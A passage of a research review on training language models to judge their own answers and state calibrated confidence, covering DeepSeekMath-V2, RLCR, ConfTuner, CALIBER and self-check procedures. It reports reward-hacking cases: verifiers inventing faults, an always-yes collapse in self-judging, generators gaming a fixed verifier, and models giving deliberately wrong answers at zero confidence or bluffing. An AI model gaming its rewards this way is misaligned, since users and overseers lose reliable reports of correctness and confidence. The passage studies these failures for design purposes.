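Pan and colleagues report that their method solves problems and judges solutions better than earlier methods, in 51 to 71% of the training time. But their rewards favour lenient verdicts. If a solution has probability p of being right, the verdict "correct" earns an average reward of p and "incorrect" earns 0.25 + 0.25p. Approving the solution therefore earns more whenever p is above one third, whereas a reward for accurate verdicts alone would set the threshold at one half. Anyone using such a model to screen answers would probably need to apply a stricter cut-off.

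### Training on verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for judging their own solutions correctly, not for solving problems. They compared this with ordinary training to solve problems, using the same number of steps, on three post-trained Qwen2.5 models. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests, followed by average solution length in tokens. The last column shows results for models that alternated between periods of training to solve and training to judge.

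| Parameters | Trained only to solve | Trained only to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% / 1,604 | 21.7% / 1,227 | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% / 3,273 | 29.5% / 1,936 | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% / 4,458 | 38.4% / 1,152 | 40.3% |

Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and wrote shorter solutions. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve.

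However, training to solve was a weak baseline. With a majority vote among 32 samples, the smallest model solved 52.2% of the MATH-500 problems before any of this training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. With single answers, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 70.9% after training to solve, but Liu and colleagues had measured 73.8% for the untrained version under somewhat different settings. The result is still notable because training to judge raised that model's score to 74.7% with no reward for solving.

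One likely reason is that judging a solution often involves solving the problem. *S²R* (2025) reports that models asked to verify a solution tend to solve the problem again and compare the answers. Rewarding correct verdicts would then indirectly reward correct solving.

Chen and colleagues instead emphasise error correction. They had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions, and the model trained to judge recovered from these more often than the model trained to solve. They suggest that this model checks its reasoning only when a check is needed, which would explain its shorter solutions. A simpler possibility is that checks tend to be short, so training on them encourages short responses in general. In the models trained by Zhang and colleagues, a check used only 24 to 35% as many tokens as a solution.

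Training to judge also helped models judge another model's solutions, but its advantage over training to solve shrank as model size increased. On solutions from a DeepSeek model, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3% after training to judge, but only to 46.0% after training to solve. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 69.5% after training to judge and 68.8% after training to solve. This was the largest model tested, so the study is only weak evidence that training to solve leaves large models poor at judging.

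### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade proofs

A program can check a final number against an answer key, but it can't check a written proof that way. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write and judge proofs. Before this training, when asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the model tended to claim that the proof was correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

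To train that verifier, the team collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier listed the faults in a proof and then gave it a score s′. Its reward depended on how close this was to the expert score s:

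score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

The verifier received a reward of 0.5 for scoring a fatally flawed proof 0.5, and no reward for scoring it 1. But the reward didn't depend on the faults it listed, so it could get the full reward by correctly scoring a flawed proof 0 while inventing the reason. Invented faults are a serious problem when a model revises its work, as in graph colouring, where GPT-4 reported links that didn't exist.

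The team therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults the verifier reported existed and justified its score. They trained it on verifier analyses that experts had graded. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score with invented faults received little reward. The average quality of the analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because those grades were also part of the reward, some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly, rather than from better analyses.

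The generator, the model that writes the proofs, started from a copy of the verifier. It wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it, and its reward combined the two:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gave its own proof, and m is the grade for the generator's written assessment. A response in the wrong format earned nothing. The table shows the case where the written assessment earns full marks (m = 1).

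| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model earns 0.24 for admitting that its proof is fatally flawed and nothing for claiming that such a proof is correct. A valid proof earns far more than even a perfectly honest assessment of a failed one, so the model gains most by finding and fixing its proof's faults before it finishes. Unlike the rewards in *FABSVer*, these don't favour leniency. If a proof must be either complete or fatally flawed, claiming success has the higher expected reward only when the proof is more likely than not to be complete.

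The verifier stayed fixed while the generator trained, so the generator could not increase its reward by lowering the verifier's standard. It could still receive the full reward for a false proof that the verifier accepted. A generator that starts as a copy of its verifier may well miss the same errors, so "honest" here means agreeing with the verifier.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier confirm or reject the faults it reported. A proof got a low score if enough analyses with confirmed faults supported that score, and a score of 1 if no attempt found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. This labeling method relies on the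 assumption that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. A flawed proof still gets a false label of 1 if every attempt misses the fault.

### What the competition results show

The contest results come from a search in which the final model both wrote and checked the proofs. The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times, or 4,096 checks per problem before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

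| Test | Result | Who judged the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Beat Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half | Experts |
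| 91 school-competition problems | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek's own verifier |
| 31 shortlisted Olympiad problems | Better proofs after revision and self-selection | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The expert-judged contests are the best evidence that the model's self-checks work. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model usually identified real faults in its proofs of the others. However, the three contests contain only 24 problems, and the paper doesn't report how often experts rejected a proof the model had accepted. The results also don't separate the benefit of good judging from that of writing and revising so many proofs.

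The experiment on the shortlisted problems tests self-assessment more directly. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each one up to seven times, stopping when it gave its own proof full marks. The proof it scored highest was better than the average attempt, and more rounds of revision raised the average. But DeepSeek's verifier graded these proofs, and the generator had been trained to predict that verifier's scores, so the two would agree on a flawed proof if they both missed the error.

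### Learning mathematics or learning style

Training a model to judge proofs may teach it what good proofs look like without making it better at following their reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues trained an open Qwen3 model to match human verdicts on about 3,000 proofs. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. With a stricter prompt, the untrained model had reached 58%.

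They then tested the judge on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer. Among the solutions the judge accepted, 60% had the right answer before training and 63% after, a difference within the normal variation between runs. But the share of right-answer solutions it accepted fell from 67% to 17%, so it had become much stricter but hardly better at telling right from wrong. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since bad reasoning can still reach the right answer, but a judge that followed the mathematics better should also have accepted fewer wrong answers relative to right ones. The researchers suspect that it had mostly learned to notice missing justifications.

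Errors in expert labels also limit how good a trained judge can become. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human verdicts in that training set were only about 90% accurate. A stronger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, already agreed with the labels on the corresponding test set 88% of the time, so the researchers used the data to train only a weaker model.

### Does the skill transfer beyond mathematics?

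Zhang et al. and Chen et al. tested their methods only on mathematics, and both describe whether the methods work in other domains as an open question. A model that has learned to judge answers by recalculating them may find that skill of little use on a factual question or a business plan.

The instruction-following experiments by Dash and colleagues are a partial test. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each request into a checklist. For example, if a request asked for three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", a response that met two of the three requirements would earn two thirds of the reward. The table shows the IFEval score after training with different judges.

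| Who judged the responses during training | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A fixed copy of the original model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| A program that applied the exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

The safeguards were to train the model's judging on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, and to penalise it for answering "yes" to items on responses that failed the checklist. Using eight votes per item also worked better than three. Together, these measures prevented the collapse and raised the score by about three points, compared with ten or eleven with an outside judge. The training lengths differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the score had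 already reached 82.4% after 200 steps.

Using the fixed copy of the original model as the judge produced no gain, even though it could not become more lenient during training. The judge's verdicts therefore also have to be accurate enough for the model to learn from.

Even the safeguarded version relied on labelled examples and on a checklist from another model, and IFEval's requirements can be checked by a program. Those program checks also exposed the always-yes collapse. On a task that no program or person could grade, the developers would have seen only the model's own grades, which went up.

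## Can a model be trained to state honest confidence?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy on the kind of question it trained on, usually with little loss of accuracy. The training has to score the confidence as well as the answer. The improvement carries over only partly to other kinds of question. Most of the evidence comes from models with 30 billion parameters or fewer.

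### Why a reward for right answers encourages bluffing

Kalai and colleagues observed that if an error and "I don't know" both score zero, in a test or in training, any guess is worthwhile. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including GPQA and SWE-bench.

A reward for right answers alone also ignores any confidence the model states. A wild guess gets the same reward whether the model calls it 5% or 99% certain, so training doesn't correct the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA. The model answered 63.0% of test questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same ECE and AUROC it would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

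Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target in their instructions, such as answering only when more than 75% sure, and set the penalty for errors to match. Whatever the target, the best policy is then to answer when the chance of being right exceeds it.

Training can also give partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns half the credit of a correct answer, a model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. This teaches it to judge whether its chance is above or below 50%, but not to distinguish 60% from 95%. Damani and colleagues tried this reward and got an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31, though they had to ask the model for a confidence number, which it had not practised giving in training.

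### A penalty that is smallest for the truth

A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that stating the true one gives the best average result. The Brier score is an example. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The squared penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

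The last term doesn't depend on q. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the penalty is smallest at q = p. The table shows the case where p is 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were just the distance between the confidence and the outcome, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.42 for reporting 70%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration.

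Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so p means the share of right answers among those that look equally good to the model. A model can therefore report its confidence honestly in this sense and still be wrong because of a misconception it cannot detect.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues subtract the squared penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

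reward = c − (q − c)²

A model trained on the penalty alone could get a perfect calibration score by giving wrong answers and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

Under the combined reward, a deliberate error with 0% confidence earns nothing. If a real attempt has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, it earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. That is 0.09 for an answer with a 30% chance of being correct and 0.49 for one with a 70% chance, so trying is always better than failing on purpose, and an answer more likely to be correct always earns more. Claiming certainty about the 70% answer would earn only 0.40 on average.

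However, the incentive to improve is weak on very hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward.

Some proper scoring rules leave the loophole open. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence, and this penalty has no upper limit. When it is subtracted from the correctness reward, an honest attempt earns less than zero on average if p, the chance of being right, is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence then earns more. In an artificial task of predicting random draws from five options, a model trained this way nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On HotpotQA, the same reward caused no such collapse and accuracy was 59.5%, so a model may never learn the behaviour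 with the highest expected reward.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They had removed some or all of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. The table gives results on HotpotQA and the average across six other tests of facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
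|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The fall in ECE on HotpotQA does not by itself show that the trained confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because a model that said "62%" every time would have an ECE of about zero. That model's Brier score would be about 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21, where lower is better. The trained confidence therefore contained only a moderate amount of information about individual answers, as the AUROC of 0.69 also suggests.

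In a second experiment, the model was trained on maths problems. Its ECE on maths was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the ordinary reward, at almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). On other subjects, RLCR lowered the ECE from 0.49 to 0.25 but also lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade the maths answers matched RLCR's ECE and was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On other subjects, RLCR was slightly better at this ranking.

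RLCR models also write an analysis of their doubts before stating their confidence, but the calibration reward seems to matter more than the analysis. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model still had an expected calibration error of 0.34 when it wrote the same kind of analysis, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without one.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a reward that is algebraically the same. The model's ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a comparison with other methods, the share of wrong answers given more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Rescaling the original model's confidence scores left that share above 50%. But the trained model got only about 27% of those questions exactly right, so a model that gave every answer 27% confidence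 would have had no wrong answers with more than 50% confidence.

### ConfTuner's penalty over every number

RLCR has the model write out a confidence and then rewards or penalises that number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead use the probabilities the model gives to all the numbers it could have written, from 0 to 100. If wᵢ is the probability of writing i and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is:

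Σᵢ wᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Suppose a model's answer is wrong, and the model would state its confidence as "90" with probability 0.8 and "50" with probability 0.2. The penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. Fine-tuning lowers this penalty by shifting probability towards smaller numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the average penalty is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

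The method needs one answer per question and a label showing whether the answer is right. Li and colleagues used 2,000 labelled HotpotQA answers, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives the ECE before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
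| GSM8K | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.21 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no questions) | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.27 |

Results varied a lot between models and subjects. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, and its ECE on school maths didn't change. Average AUROC rose for all three models, to between 0.67 and 0.69, but Ministral's stayed at 0.51 on StrategyQA. Its confidence scores there became more realistic but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

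### Asking before the answer, after it, or both

Confidence stated before a model attempts a problem should match its usual success rate on that problem, as with P(IK). Afterwards, the model can also consider how this attempt went, so its confidence should be higher if the attempt succeeded than if it failed.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a model to state both numbers, scoring the first against the share of sampled attempts that succeed and the second against whether the given answer is right. They compared this method with simplified versions of earlier ones on two Cohere models, with every method trained on the same maths problems. Each table cell gives ECE, then AUROC, on new maths problems.

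| When the model states confidence, and the training target | 7 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training on confidence | 0.211 / 0.50 | 0.162 / 0.53 |
| Before: share of attempts that succeed | 0.070 / 0.68 | 0.023 / 0.51 |
| After: whether this answer is right (RLCR) | 0.092 / 0.75 | 0.029 / 0.81 |
| After: share of attempts that succeed | 0.079 / 0.79 | 0.039 / 0.79 |
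| After: an average of the two targets | 0.059 / 0.78 | 0.027 / 0.81 |
| Both before and after (CALIBER) | 0.028 / 0.81 | 0.022 / 0.80 |

CALIBER was clearly better calibrated than the other methods in the smaller model. In the larger model, it was about as well calibrated as RLCR, since a difference of 0.007 in ECE on 1,000 problems is probably noise. Its accuracy was at most 2.1 points below that of the best method.

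CALIBER's advantage was clearer on subjects outside the training. On trivia, the smaller model's ECE was 0.082 with CALIBER and 0.121 with the next best method. Swapping the two targets, so that the model was trained to give the chance that this answer was correct first and the share of successes second, raised the ECE in all six comparisons outside mathematics. This supports matching each target to what the model knows when it gives the number. For the larger model, though, the swapped version seems to have followed a different training schedule, which may explain part of the difference.

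Solving the problem changed the model's confidence surprisingly little. On subjects outside mathematics, the smaller model's stated confidence was on average 5.0 points higher after solving than before when its answer was right, and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong.

### Why old habits survive the training

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it produces. Reasoning models mostly state a few high confidences, so they seldom find out what a low one would have earned. Wang and colleagues express this as a formula. Training changes the score behind each possible confidence value in proportion to:

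πᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

Here πᵢ is the probability that the model outputs value i, uᵢ is the average reward for that value, and ū is the model's current average reward. If the model outputs "30%" one time in a thousand, the push towards that value is at most 0.001, even when 30% is correct. The same formula gives the slope of ConfTuner's penalty. ConfTuner computes the penalty over every number, so the result doesn't depend on which numbers happen to be sampled, but rare numbers still get a weak push. This may be one reason Qwen improved so little.

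Wang and colleagues report that RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE during training without raising its AUROC. They conclude that the model only shifted its stated confidence among a few numbers it already used often. In their test results, however, average AUROC on maths was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training. So the model did learn to separate right answers from wrong ones better, though its habit of using those few numbers limited how much it learned.

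Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target is still 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It learns to state confidence from all of these responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones.

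Starting reinforcement learning from the CalibSFT model lowered ECE and raised AUROC for all five methods tested. For RLCR, average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. CalibSFT alone was less useful outside maths, where it cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

### What a low calibration error can hide

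A model can be calibrated on average but overconfident on the questions where errors matter most. Suppose it answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. With equal numbers of each, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is 20 points too high on the hard questions.

Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this after RLCR training. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a set of difficult quantitative problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Another of their methods had an average ECE of 0.12 across eight maths tests, but 0.29 on MinervaMath. Starting from CalibSFT reduced the MinervaMath ECE to 0.09.

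One trained model seems to have come close to the extreme case of stating its average success rate every time. In the CALIBER comparison, the larger model that stated its confidence only before answering had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.143, almost exactly what it would have got by stating its overall accuracy of 83% for every problem.

An overconfident model can also look calibrated when its accuracy happens to match its confidence. Damani and colleagues' ordinary model gave confidence levels of 85 to 100% on every test, and it appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because it got about 90% of those questions right.

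All these training methods need labels from outside the model. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can't work out for itself which of its sampled answers are right, although it can often check whether they agree. This fits the earlier proof that nobody can reliably estimate calibration without labels. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by putting a model's record from a scored confidence game into the prompt, but it still uses known answers to score the game. That record alone lowered average ECE only from 0.31 to 0.28.

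Training on labels from one subject only partly calibrates a model on another. On SimpleQA, where Finlay and colleagues' models answered only about 5% of questions correctly, the larger CALIBER model had an ECE of 0.40 after maths training. That was far better than the 0.94 after training on right answers alone, but it still implies an average stated confidence of around 45%. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA also remained inconsistent on unfamiliar tests. When it gave several conflicting answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

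## What makes a self-check more reliable without retraining?

A self-check becomes more reliable when it adds something the first attempt lacked, such as more computation, a narrower question or evidence from outside the model. Outside evidence has helped most, as long as it tests what the user asked for. More computation and narrower questions add no new knowledge, so they mainly catch slips. All of these procedures take extra resources, and some make the answers worse.

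### Checking many answers many times

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both to solve problems and to check the solutions. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked the promising ones 50 times each. In every check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. A solution's score was the share of checks that accepted it.

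When the three highest-scoring solutions were within five percentage points of each other and gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs. It found the points where two solutions diverged and decided which was right at each one, repeating every comparison 100 times. The table shows the number of problems solved.

| | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench maths (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
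|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Repeated checks | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Repeated checks, then comparison | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

On MATH, the repeated checks beat the vote only when the model also compared solutions. The three leading solutions to each problem had an average score of nearly 90%, so the scores alone hardly separated them. Models often can't find an error by themselves, but a disagreement between two solutions shows them where to look.

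The checks used thousands of calls per problem and the vote only 200, so the comparison didn't give both methods the same number of calls. But more votes would not have closed the gap on AIME, where voting over 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than voting over 50. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the right answer, 601. The checks accepted the right solution 98% of the time and the solutions that answered 1 no more than 36% of the time.

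The model also chose among its solutions more accurately as it wrote more of them, even counting only problems where at least one solution was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more likely to include a correct solution that is also clearly written, and so easier to verify.

These results come from single runs of a 2024 model, and AIME had only 15 problems. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the full procedure cost about $650 per problem, or $200 if ten quick checks first removed weak solutions. Using the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checking cut this to $12. That version still solved seven AIME problems but did no better than the vote on MATH (456 against 460).

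Comparing solutions can also be a better use of a fixed number of calls. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models rate their own solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. Solution i's overall score is a weighted share of its wins:

score of i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvᵢⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = |rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9

Here r is a rating, and v is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Near-ties get a small minimum weight. A solution that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7 scores 0.86, because the clear win counts six times as much as the narrow loss. To save calls, the program mostly pairs solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

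A model can choose among its own answers more reliably by comparing them in pairs than by rating each one separately. With a total of 64 calls for writing and checking, Qwen3-4B solved about 45% of programming problems when it compared pairs and 33% when it rated programs separately. The separate ratings often bunched at the top of the scale. On one problem, the model gave 12 of its 16 programs a perfect 10, though only four were right. Comparing pairs also helped Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among its patches for 300 real software problems without running them. It fixed 33.3% by comparing pairs, 28.3% by rating patches separately, and 26.3% when it always submitted its first patch.

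Another way to separate bunched ratings is to average all the ratings the model might have given, weighted by probability. If a model assigns a 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to a rating of 8, the average is 7.4, while the most probable rating is 7. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, tested this averaging with a finer rating scale on pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, and the judge picked the successful attempt 77.5% of the time, up from 73.1%. Averaging 16 repeated judgments instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Other agents had made these attempts, so a model judging its own might gain less. Repeated checks also can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

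### Asking smaller questions

A model can answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a longer answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) turned this into a procedure in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its claims, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In the most careful versions, it answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't copy the draft's mistakes.

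In one example, a model asked to list politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked only where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago. Across 56 such list questions, about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names.

The procedure raised the share of correct names to 29% when the model did everything in one prompt and to 36% when it answered the questions without seeing the draft. But it also shortened the lists. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of correct names fell by over a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

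The tradeoff was much better on short biographies. Adding a step that compared each new answer with the draft raised the share of supported facts from 56% to 71%, while the number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. This implies that wrong facts per biography fell by about half, from about 7.3 to 3.5, while the number of right ones barely changed.

Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions, because the models tended to answer yes to whatever a yes-or-no question suggested. "Where was Clinton born?" is therefore a better check than "Was Clinton born in New York?" But if the model has wrongly learned that Clinton was born in New York, it will answer both questions incorrectly. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection for engineering, where answers often depend on detailed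 and recent information.

Barkallah and colleagues divide proofs in a similar way. In their method, pseudo-formalization, a model rewrites a proof in ordinary language as separate modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks each module while assuming that the earlier results it uses are correct, because it checks those separately. A final prompt then has the model decide which objections matter.

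In one olympiad proof, an early result showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The model detected the error because the module stated exactly what the early result had proved.

On the *Hard2Verify* proofs, eight runs of this method found about as many wrong steps as eight ordinary checks of the whole proof, with 28% fewer false alarms. A harder test used 16 research-level proofs in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A single run of GPT-5.5 found 66% of those errors with the method and 54% without it, a difference of about three errors. Precision was nearly equal. In 100 research papers whose authors later acknowledged errors, GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after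 eight runs. The checkers hadn't written any of these proofs, so the results are only indirect evidence about self-checks.

Splitting a solution into parts isn't enough by itself. Rewriting a proof into modules and checking it in a single call also beat the ordinary check, so part of the benefit comes from stating the premises. Zhao and colleagues found that checking parts of a solution in separate conversations made Gemini's verdicts worse. On MATH, the false acceptance rate rose from 17% to 23% and the false rejection rate from 14% to 19%. The separated parts may have lacked context that the pseudo-formal modules include.

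In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model splits a solution into parts, proposes specific errors, and votes on whether each one is real. When both methods were held to the same limit on rejecting correct solutions, this caught at least as many wrong solutions as repeated votes on the whole solution at every token budget shown.

### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program can reveal an error that the model would miss by reading it, but the result depends on who wrote the tests. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) had Qwen3.6-35B write five programs for each of about 960 programming problems, in each of three runs. Different selectors then chose one program from each set. The table compares their choices with always submitting the first program, which was right in 2,089 of 2,888 cases. In another 339 cases, the first program was wrong but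 at least one of the others was right.

| Selector | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written by a model | 80 | 2 | +2.7 points |
| A model from the same family | 199 | 98 | +3.5 points |
| The problem's public tests | 235 | 0 | +8.1 points |
| A perfect selector | 339 | 0 | +11.7 points |

The public tests gave the right verdict on 93% of the programs and the model-written tests on 53%. Accepting every program would have been right about 72% of the time, so the model-written tests must have rejected many correct programs. These tests did little harm because the system kept the first program whenever none of the five passed.

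Public tests aren't always available, and passing them shows only that the program gave the expected outputs on the tested inputs. Someone still has to judge whether those outputs are what the user wanted and whether the tests cover the important cases.

For maths answers, a simple tool that matches equal values, such as 1/2 and 0.5, can help. Hu used one to group equivalent answers and choose from the largest group, which raised accuracy by 4.7 points over an ordinary majority vote. When a language model chose among the same answers, accuracy was 3.2 points lower than with the vote.

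A search can supply a fact the model never learned. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' biography test, the search-based system PerplexityAI did better than self-checking on very rare facts but worse on more common ones. The systems used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. The source a search finds may also be wrong, concern a different person, or fail to support the claim.

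Proof checkers offer a much stronger guarantee. In Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules and the stated assumptions. An invalid argument can't pass just by sounding convincing, as it can when a language model does the checking.

But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. For example, Lean's natural-number subtraction gives 2 − 3 = 0, so a formal statement that looks like the question can mean something else. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that when a model writes the statement and chooses which cases to cover, those choices are still the model's own claims. It also describes a checker that passed all 42 of its unit tests but failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong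 subproblems.

Even a person can write the wrong formal statement, as Khaitan and colleagues did when they left a condition out of two conjectures. Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the question and look for added assumptions. Much research mathematics also can't yet be checked this way, because Lean's libraries don't cover it and, as Barkallah and colleagues note, formalising it can take experts months or years.

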